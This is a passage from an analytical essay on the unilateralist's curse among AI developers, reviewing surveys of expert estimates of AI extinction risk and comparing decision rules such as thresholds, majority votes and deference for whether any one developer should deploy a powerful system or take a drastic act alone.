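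Each new developer able to act also gives the existing developers another rival to fear. As the table shows, going from two developers to five raises the chance of a harmful act from 39% to 96% if each developer's fear increases the others'. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to act before the newcomers arrive. *AGI Ruin* explicitly argues that developers must carry out a pivotal act while only one or a few of them have AGI, because a competitor might otherwise destroy the world within months. This deadline puts the most pressure on a leader that expects newcomers to be reckless. If the leader expects them to be careful, the danger comes instead from the most pessimistic developer among those who catch up.

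Monitoring rivals helps in the early stages. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring shows a rival to be years from deployment, the leader can ignore the race and judge its own system on its merits. Near the end monitoring can do harm, because a lagging developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in what it regards as self-defence. Tan recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing. This would reassure a laggard that fears losing, but one that fears the rival's system will kill everybody would still want to deploy first.

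### When the extreme estimate is right

The pessimist can reasonably reply that the most extreme estimate may be the most accurate. If four developers think the default is fairly safe because they share a blind spot, the fifth may be the only one to see the danger. Dismissing an estimate just because it is an outlier would mean dismissing it even when it is right.

Because the most favourable developer is selected for its high estimate, it has probably overrated its act, even if the act is a good one. If the act in the worked example had been worth +0.20 instead of −0.20, the most favourable of the five developers would have valued it at +0.43 on average. The overestimate would still have been 0.23, but going ahead would have been right. An inflated estimate can therefore have the right sign, and correcting it need not change the decision.

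The stronger evidence against a lone deployer is that the other developers declined. For example, if deployment is equally likely beforehand to be worth +0.20 or −0.20, and each developer judges it correctly 84% of the time, one developer's judgement shifts the odds by a factor of 5.3. If four developers independently decline and a fifth wants to proceed, the fifth's favourable judgement cancels one refusal, and the other three make the odds about 149 to 1 that deployment is harmful. The fifth developer's judgement would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time to outweigh all four refusals.

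The odds fall to 50-50 if all four relied on the same flawed test, and the refusals are no evidence at all if the four would have declined whatever they believed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this last point to an actor that holds back because the others did. It may realise that they could have held back for the same reason, in which case their restraint is no evidence about the act and it must return to its own judgement. A developer that wants to learn from its rivals' restraint therefore has to find out why they held back.

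Bostrom and colleagues consider a historical version of the pessimist's reply. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Had he deferred to that group, the papers would have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider group than those with access might have voted for the leak. The second suggestion matters for AI because a developer that is the only one of five willing to deploy may have a good deal of support among researchers who have no system to deploy, or may face even firmer opposition from them.

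How much weight a pessimist's estimate deserves also depends on whether anyone can check it before the pessimist acts. If the forecast is that a particular rival will deploy a dangerous system within a year, the pessimist can question that rival, inspect it or bargain with it. A forecast that catastrophe will come sooner or later, whoever is in the lead, cannot be checked this way, but it usually leaves more time to gather evidence and persuade the others. The hardest case is a developer that expects disaster within weeks and cannot reveal why. It has no time to check its estimate, and the others cannot tell whether it has seen something they missed.

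## Surveys: how far estimates of AI risk differ

The more developers' errors vary, the more likely it is that one developer will take a harmful step alone. Nobody can measure those errors because the true risk is unknown, but surveys show how much people's estimates differ.

### AI researchers

The newest large survey with published probabilities is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The research group, which has run such surveys since 2016, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied.

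One survey question asked how likely it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1% and 25%, and answers as high as 100%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the previous round, from October 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered. Of these, 1,321 were asked the same question, and they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median therefore doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People probably favour round numbers when they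 answer such questions, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

When estimates differ this much, even a small group is likely to include someone with an extreme view. In the 2024 survey, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, so the chance that a random group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.74^5, or 78%. In the opening case, where everyone put the danger of deployment at 20%, a developer who put the default risk at 25% would deploy. If the survey answers were estimates of default risk, 78% of such groups would include a developer willing to deploy.

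But real developers are not a random sample of researchers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. Self-selection can also shift the answers substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a public event at Harvard answered a version of the same question beforehand, with a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded", which may account for some of the difference.

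### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had 339 experts at its launch in November 2025, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). The institute asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

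The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's summary gives medians but not the spread of the estimates.

In an earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A typical expert therefore differed from the panel's average by about as much as their own stated uncertainty. Experts who take that uncertainty seriously have good reason to regard a colleague's different answer as plausible and give it some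 weight. This result covers many kinds of question, though, and experts may be less willing to change their forecasts about extinction.

The institute's earlier study, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.1%. Individual estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were much further apart. With seven people who answered zero excluded, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

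| Who answered | When | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, from 1,580 in the whole survey | December 2024 | Same | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25% |
| Experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% | Medians only |
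| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Same | 2.1% | Medians only |
| Experts on the 2026 panel | May–June 2026 | Same | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Medians only |

Much higher figures usually refer to disasters far smaller than extinction. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, questioned in three rounds in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was an outcome such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

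### People inside AI companies

Few of the people who could order a deployment appear in these surveys, so their estimates have to come from public statements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" that prominent people had given by August 2025, but does not date each statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10–25%, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, gave 10–30%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than either.

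Another estimate came out in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, but gave no number.

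*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His estimate comes from interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which admits that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

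It is hard to know how closely such statements match private beliefs. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the same interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Coxon thinks that the bias runs the other way among executives, and that they choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

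Amodei's and Musk's ranges overlap almost entirely, but the two company heads could still disagree, because each could think the other's system is the most likely cause of disaster.

### What the answers leave out

The curse depends on the gain each developer expects from a drastic act, and none of these surveys asked about that. Two developers could both put the risk from AI at 10%, while one believes a pivotal act would cut it to 5% and the other believes it would raise it to 30%. They would give the same survey answer, but only the first would act. The answers also don't measure default risk, because a respondent may be counting futures in which somebody attempts a drastic act and it goes wrong. The spread of answers therefore doesn't show how much of the selected error comes from pessimism.

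Two survey questions compare one pace of AI development with another. The 2026 panel's median forecast rises from 2% under slow progress to 10% under rapid progress, so its median expert expects a slower path to be a good deal safer. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, so people who broadly accept that there is some risk still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, a global slowdown differs from one developer imposing its will on the rest.

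Similar views can produce very different estimates when the dates or conditions differ. If the danger stayed constant, Hubinger's 10% in a decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, close to Irving's figure with no time limit. If most of the danger lies in the next decade, their views do differ. Someone who agreed with Williams that the risk is 70% without regulation, but thought there was an 80% chance of regulation that would cut it to 2%, would put the overall risk at about 16%.

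Respondents may also not pay close attention to such details. In 2023 researchers gave a mean of 14.4% when a question limited the period to 100 years, only slightly less than the 16.2% they gave with no limit. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said much the same in September 2026 ("Nobody knows how to estimate it"), though he called 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate. This is a strong objection to treating the median as a measurement of the risk. It matters less for the unilateralist's curse, since a developer can act on a poorly founded belief as readily as on a well-founded one. However, a stated probability may not guide action at all. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk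 as their main concern.

### Whether discussion narrows the differences

The organisers of the 2022 tournament had experts and superforecasters discuss their forecasts in teams and offered money for accuracy, expecting the two groups to converge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in most categories of risk they did not. After months of exchange, the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still nearly six times the superforecasters', a gap of about 10 percentage points. For all causes together, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' medians as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' as 9% and 1%. These are final medians, so the groups may have started further apart, but they still ended far from agreement.

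In April and May 2023 the institute followed this up with a study of why people disagree about AI. It recruited eleven people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were worried that it would. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, so the two groups largely matched people's usual ways of making forecasts. A superforecaster might start from how rarely anything has killed a tenth of humanity, while an AI specialist might start from what future systems may be able to do.

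Different assumptions about the speed of AI progress could produce a gap about as large as the tournament's, where superforecasters were at 2.1% and experts at 12%. The 2026 panel's median expert gave 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Two people who agreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be could still differ by that much if only one of them expected it soon. Time will settle at least part of such a disagreement, though perhaps after somebody has acted.

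Deferring to a group works less well here than in the formal model, where errors are random. Suppose every expert held the experts' median estimate of 12% and every superforecaster held the superforecasters' 2.1%. In a group of three experts and two superforecasters, the median estimate would be 12%, but replacing one expert with a superforecaster would lower it to 2.1%, so the group's answer would depend on who was invited. Deference would still stop a lone developer from acting on a private mistake, but it would not show whether the experts' or the superforecasters' starting point was right.

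Developers could also narrow their differences by consulting AI systems, whose estimates agree far more closely than people's do. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers'. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have already written, including published polls. Five developers who each moved towards the models' figure would be less likely to include an extreme pessimist, but they would have no new evidence about the risk and would all share any error in the figure.

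## Decision rules that would correct the error

Developers can avoid the unilateralist's curse without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, by changing the rule they use to turn their estimates into decisions. Most such rules require a meeting or a vote, but an actor can apply one of them alone by reasoning like a careful bidder in an auction.

Careful bidders discount their bids, which economists call bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that an actor in a unilateralist situation make a similar adjustment by valuing the act as if its own decision were decisive.

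### A higher bar for acting alone

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which the true values of possible acts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the actors' errors also have variance 1. A lone actor should then act whenever its estimate is above zero. Two actors who cannot communicate do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54. For four actors the best threshold is 1, which equals the standard deviation of the errors.

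An actor with an estimate of exactly 1, knowing nothing about the other three, would expect the true value to be 0.5, because half the variation in estimates comes from error. But its choice matters only if the other three estimates are all below 1. Taking that into account lowers the expected value from 0.5 to zero, which is why the threshold is 1.

For five actors, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13. If they all adopt it, the chance that at least one takes an act worth −1 falls from 57.8% to 8.0%. But the group then misses an act worth +1 about 5% of the time, which naive actors almost never do. The same rule, with the sign reversed, applies to blocking. If each of five developers refused to join a pause only when it estimated the pause's value at below −1.13, they would block a pause worth +1 about 8% of the time instead of 57.8%.

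The threshold depends on the number of actors, which a developer may not know. If each of the five believes it has only one rival, they all use a threshold of 0.54, and there is a 27% chance that at least one takes the harmful act.

The reasoning also applies to timing. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that moving much earlier than anyone else would is some evidence of moving too early. The discount should therefore be largest for the earliest dates and shrink towards the time when others would probably act anyway. A developer that expects to be alone in favouring deployment this year, but expects others to agree in two years, has more reason to doubt its judgement now than it will then.

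### Why following your own signal is not an equilibrium

The argument about being decisive comes partly from research on juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) study juries that must be unanimous to convict. Under this rule, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else has also voted to convict. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore reason that, if the vote matters, eleven others must have seen evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict. They show that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury.

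*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* models a group of scientists who have made a dangerous discovery that any one of them could publish. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, and every signal has the same probability of being right. The scientists all want the same outcome.

Suppose five scientists each receive a signal that is 75% accurate, and each follows their own. A scientist with a favourable signal changes the outcome only if the other four all received unfavourable ones. The favourable signal cancels one of these, and each of the remaining three triples the odds that publication is bad. Those odds are 27 to 1, so the scientist should stay silent. Everyone following their own signal is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

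Permanent silence is not an equilibrium either. If every scientist always stayed silent, their silence would give no information about their signals. A scientist with a favourable signal would then be 75% confident that publication is good, and should publish.

The equilibrium that the essay derives lies between these two. Scientists with unfavourable signals stay silent, and each scientist with a favourable signal publishes with a probability x that leaves a decisive scientist exactly indifferent. For n scientists with signals of accuracy p, and errors that are equally costly in both directions, the solution is:

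r = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n − 1))

x = (r − 1) / (rp − (1 − p))

With 15 scientists and 75% accuracy, a scientist who receives a favourable signal publishes with probability x, about 15%. Any given scientist then stays silent 89.1% of the time if publication is good and 96.4% of the time if it is bad, a ratio r of 1.082. One scientist's silence is therefore only weak evidence that publication is bad, but fourteen silences together triple the odds that it is, which exactly offsets one favourable signal.

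In this equilibrium, somebody publishes a harmful discovery about 43% of the time, and nobody publishes a good one about 18% of the time. As the number of scientists grows, these figures approach 42% and 19%. By comparison, 15 naive scientists would publish a harmful discovery 98.7% of the time, and a larger group almost certainly would. But a majority vote among the same 15 scientists, with the same signals, errs only 1.7% of the time.

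Averaged over good and bad discoveries, the careful scientists err 30% of the time, while one scientist deciding for everybody would err 25% of the time. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) helps to explain why. He proves that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is a Nash equilibrium, but he notes that they could plausibly do better by taking different roles. For example, the scientists could let one of them decide, though they would have to arrange this beforehand.

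Armstrong also shows that this kind of random equilibrium is weak, because a single actor can stop restraining itself without changing the expected result. If one of the 15 scientists published on every favourable signal, the error rate would stay at 30%. It would rise to 33% if two did so, and to 49% if all did. No one has an individual reason to keep to exactly the right degree of restraint, so the equilibrium offers little protection against a gradual loss of restraint.

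The results are more hopeful in the model with normal errors. Sandberg's measure, the average gain per opportunity when good and bad acts are equally common, is 0.28 for one actor. With the best thresholds it rises to 0.33 for five actors and 0.35 for twenty, so extra actors help as long as they all use those thresholds. This is because an estimate in this model can be high enough to be strong evidence, whereas a scientist in the other model never has more than one 75% signal. Developers judging an untested AI system are probably closer to the scientists, since it is hard to get overwhelming evidence that a system is safe before using it.

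### When inaction looks worse than error

The figures change if a harmful publication and a missed opportunity are not equally bad. The essay uses q for how probable it must be that the act is good for an actor to be indifferent between acting and not acting. If a harmful publication is one and a half times as bad as a missed opportunity, q is 0.6. With many scientists and 75% signals, harmful publications then fall to 29%, but missed opportunities rise to 35%. If a harmful publication is three times as bad, q is 0.75 and nobody publishes.

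A developer that is pessimistic about what happens if no one acts has the opposite bias. If it thinks that missing a good pivotal act would be nine times as bad as carrying out a harmful one, q is 0.1. If there are three such developers and their signals are only 60% accurate, one that gets a favourable signal and assumes its choice is decisive puts the chance that the act is good at 40%. That is far above its 10% threshold, so it acts even though it thinks the act will probably do harm. Conditioning on being decisive therefore does least to restrain the developers that most fear the result of holding back. It corrects their estimate of whether the act is good but not their view of the stakes, which may be mistaken.

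Real people follow this reasoning only in part. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that under unanimity many individuals voted roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions matched its predictions less well.

### Three routes to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that accepts any policy that lifts the curse, so actors do not have to do this mathematics. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the group should expect to carry out neither too many acts nor too few. This standard applies to the policy as a whole, judged in advance, and a single decision made under it can still turn out badly. They describe three ways to meet it: shared deliberation, adjusted belief, and deference in action alone.

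Shared deliberation means exchanging data and reasoning before anybody decides. In the model this is the best remedy, because five actors who pool their estimates get a much more accurate one. In practice it takes a lot of time and effort, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to disclose the information at all, as it is for the scientists. A developer who explains why its system could stop all rivals may be telling them how to build one. People also often disagree even when they are fully informed.

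Partial versions of this approach also help. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* extends its example of ten organisations, each wrong one time in ten, by supposing that others search their plans for flaws (red teaming). If internal checks cut the error rate to 7% and outside checks cut it to 3%, the chance that all ten avoid a harmful step rises from about 35% to about 74%.

Deliberation can also change which decision rule is best. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the jury model and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. The case against unanimity is therefore strongest when actors cannot talk before they decide.

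Under the adjusted-belief approach, each actor revises its estimate in light of the others' disagreement. Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree if their current estimates are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues think the assumption of identical priors is a problem, and it looks particularly doubtful for AI, where one developer may start from the record of past technologies and another from theoretical arguments about superintelligence. The thresholds also belong to this approach, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations or express the value of a real act as a single number.

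An actor can leave the decision to the group while still believing that deployment is right. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* describes a further benefit. Agreement between people who formed their views separately is strong evidence, but that evidence is lost when people feel pressure to think alike. A vote among developers would therefore be much less informative if they conformed in their opinions as well as their actions.

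### What to defer to

Actors can avoid the curse by deferring to almost any fixed decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues start with a deliberately silly norm, under which only the tallest person able to act may do so, and must follow their own judgement. This works because the decision-maker is not selected for optimism. But the norm does not protect against that person's errors, and few people would accept it.

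A more acceptable norm is to obey existing laws and customs that work against unilateral action. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force but may still have helped. However, existing institutions may be biased, and where no international law applies, deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the act is the most likely to permit it.

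Armstrong, in his reply to the 2016 paper, has more faith in institutions. He expects the countries affected by a plan to cool the planet to negotiate at length, as they have over pollution, and to share their information and their estimates of the benefits as they do. They would then overcome the curse without having heard of it. But he also describes how institutions fail to handle rare, extreme dangers. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by citing internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. These safeguards are normal in science, but they were not designed for a small chance of a pandemic. An AI company that relies on its own safety board is in much the same position.

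Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create a procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a more general norm, under which actors press for a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result, and encourage others to accept it.

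A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one extreme opinion cannot decide the outcome, as it can when the group averages its estimates. In the opening case, four developers estimate that deployment lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the fifth estimates that it raises it by 20. The average is −4, so the group declines. If the fifth put the default risk at 70% instead of 40%, its estimate would rise to +50 and the average to +2, so the group would deploy, though a vote would still go four to one against. Averaging also gives a developer who wants to deploy a reason to exaggerate the default risk.

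If the actors cannot hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it thinks a majority would be in favour. This works as well as a real vote if everyone predicts the others correctly. But an actor with no information about the others will usually predict that they agree with it, and in the model the imagined vote then gives the same result as the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues therefore say that imagining a vote helps only if the actors most in favour realise that they are unusually optimistic. A developer could learn that it is unusually optimistic from its rivals' public statements, or from seeing that they could have deployed and did not.

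Some rules fall between free action and a majority vote, such as requiring any two of the five actors to agree. The table compares the rules, assuming the actors' errors are independent. The last column gives the average gain per opportunity, as before.

| Rule for five actors | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 is missed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
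| One arbitrary member decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Any two must agree | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| Each uses the threshold of 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| All pool their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

The order matches what Bostrom and colleagues report, including their finding that the threshold and the arbitrary decider come fairly close to the rules that need communication. Requiring one supporter closes more than half of the gap between naive action and perfect knowledge. But it leaves a larger chance of harm than the threshold or a vote, so it is better suited to ordinary risks than to irreversible acts that would be catastrophic if they failed.

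### Who gets a vote

The voting norms give a vote to those able to carry out the act, mainly because this group is usually easy to identify, but restricting the vote to them is not obviously fair. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three actors able to carry out an act support it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong for the two to get their way.

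The group may also judge badly, because those who acquired the means to act probably viewed the act more favorably from the start. If five voters each overestimate the act's value by 0.5 on average, a majority wrongly supports an act worth −1 about 17% of the time, compared with 3% without the bias. Voting still helps, since the act would happen 84% of the time if any one of the same five could act alone. But voting cannot remove a bias that all the voters share, and the AI researchers who might have corrected it may be missing from the vote because they chose not to build powerful systems.

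Outsiders may lack the relevant information. The scientists cannot ask the public whether to publish a method for making HIV airborne without revealing that such a method exists. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues propose that the scientists imagine how outsiders who knew the secret would vote on releasing it to a world that did not. This is hard to answer honestly, and the people answering are the insiders whose judgement is in doubt. An independent evaluator with confidential access to an AI system might work better, because it could see the evidence without having a system of its own to deploy.

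A vote among those with access would probably have prevented Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which makes the leak a useful test of these decision rules. The 2013 paper points out that the people who would have valued the disclosure most, such as the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere, could not have made it themselves. A reader of *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, which is that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. If so, they were not disinterested, and their opposition was poor evidence that the leak would do harm.

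Ellsberg's case shows that deferring to a group goes wrong when the group has something to hide, because the principle of deference assumes that the others are judging the common good. An employee who wants to reveal a safety failure at an AI company should therefore not treat the company's reluctance as a set of independent refusals. A developer who wants to deploy a powerful system has less reason to dismiss its rivals' objections. The rivals have an interest in the outcome, but so does the developer, and a mistaken deployment is more likely than a mistaken leak to endanger everyone.

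The principle could also help groups that are better left divided. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses in a cartel that any of them could break up by leaving. If they all learned to defer to each other, the cartel would last longer, and the bosses may believe that they serve the common good. Similarly, five AI developers that learned to restrain each other's deployments could also agree to withhold evidence from regulators or keep newcomers out. Including governments or outside experts in the decision reduces this danger but makes agreement slower.

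Another difficulty is a member who wants to vote but won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations deciding whether to cool the planet. Four agree to respect a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and because exclusion might encourage nations to accept the rule.

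In the model, the fifth nation's vote makes no difference to whether the act happens. If it favours the act, it acts anyway. If it opposes the act, the act needs the support of three of the other four, whether or not the fifth votes. For an act worth −1, the chance of harm is 17% either way, compared with 3% if all five are bound. Excluding the fifth nation is therefore useful only as an incentive. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests bargaining with such an actor instead. The others could improve the alternative to its plan, or offer it support on another question in return for restraint on this one.

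### When only some actors comply

The principle measures a policy by what would happen if everyone followed it, but careful developers may well follow it while others don't. If three of the five abstain altogether from an act worth −1, the chance that somebody does it falls only from 58% to 29%. The first developer to abstain lowers the chance by 8 percentage points and the last lowers it by 16, because a single remaining actor can do the harm.

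The two who remain are also unlikely to be typical. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that actors who make more errors, or worry less about risk, will act alone more often and may carry out the act less competently. Suppose that two of the five developers make errors twice as large as the other three. The chance of harm then starts at 72%. It falls to 52% if the three careful developers abstain, and to 40% if the two careless ones do. Persuading the less careful developers to abstain therefore reduces the risk more, though they are probably the hardest to persuade.

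In this model, abstaining never makes things worse, because the act does the same harm whoever takes it. A developer that thinks its own system is safer will object that if it holds back, a more dangerous system may be deployed instead. The objection can be sound if a careless rival is about to deploy and the careful developer could prevent it. But Tan's saviour premium also depends on a developer's belief that its own system is superior, so that belief needs support from someone other than the developer.

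A lone developer that holds back may still influence others. If it tells them that it could have deployed and why it chose not to, they gain evidence they would otherwise lack. The effect described in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* depends entirely on such evidence. But developers may be unwilling to announce a dangerous capability, and an announcement could alarm a rival into hurrying.

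### The pessimist's reply

A developer who expects disaster may reject all of these rules because it thinks the other developers have worse judgement. The calculation that one favourable view cannot outweigh four refusals assumed that each developer judges correctly 84% of the time. If the fifth developer thinks the other four are right only 55% of the time, their refusals together shift the odds against deployment by a factor of about 2.2, while its own judgement shifts them in favour by a factor of 5.3, so it should go ahead. The same holds whenever it thinks the others are right less than about 60% of the time.

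This may sometimes be true, for instance if the fifth developer has run a test that the others have not. But it is easy to believe without good reason, because people tend to favour their own ideas, and each of the five developers could say the same about the other four.

A developer can lose more by wrongly trusting its own judgment over a majority vote than by wrongly deferring to the vote. Suppose the fifth developer is right 84% of the time and each of the others is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is then right 77% of the time, so the fifth developer loses about 7 percentage points by deferring. If instead the fifth is right 60% of the time and each of the others 84%, the vote is right 94% of the time, and the fifth gains 34 points by deferring. With these numbers, it should accept the vote unless it is more than about 82% sure that it is the better judge.

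A developer can defer to a group's decision without believing that the group has better judgement. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this deference with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which a person should accept an authority if doing so would help them better follow the reasons that already apply to them. A driver, for example, can obey a traffic light without thinking it wiser than she is. A developer might likewise accept a vote because the world is more dangerous if every developer acts on the belief that its own judgement is exceptional than if none does. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people with different moral theories could accept this norm, some as a moral principle in its own right and others as a guide to serving the common good.

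The pessimist can answer that it would accept the rule if the others did, but that they won't. Even then, instead of relying on its first estimate, it can use a threshold or ask for one other competent developer to support its plan.

A better objection is that the model assumes the developers are all judging the same act, and they would not be. The others can vote sensibly on the fifth developer's system only if they can examine it, so the developers would have to agree in advance on what evidence a proposer must show, and to whom.

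Agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance is the best answer to a developer who says it has no time for a vote. Five developers could, for example, name a panel now that can decide within days, or require a second signature for any deployment of this kind. A developer that later believes disaster is weeks away would then have someone to convince. If it had earlier refused to set up such a procedure, lack of time would be a weaker excuse.

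## Laboratory experiments on bidding, voting and acting alone

To correct for the curse without holding a vote, a developer has to reason about a situation it cannot observe, in which everyone else has declined. Economists have long tested whether people reason this way when they bid or vote, and a few researchers have tested it in groups where any one person can act for all. People usually make only part of the correction.

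### Bidding for something of unknown value

The simplest test is a common-value auction, in which the item is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows how much. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned a jar of coins, and Kagel and Levin (1986) also ran common-value auctions. Winners in such experiments tend to lose money.

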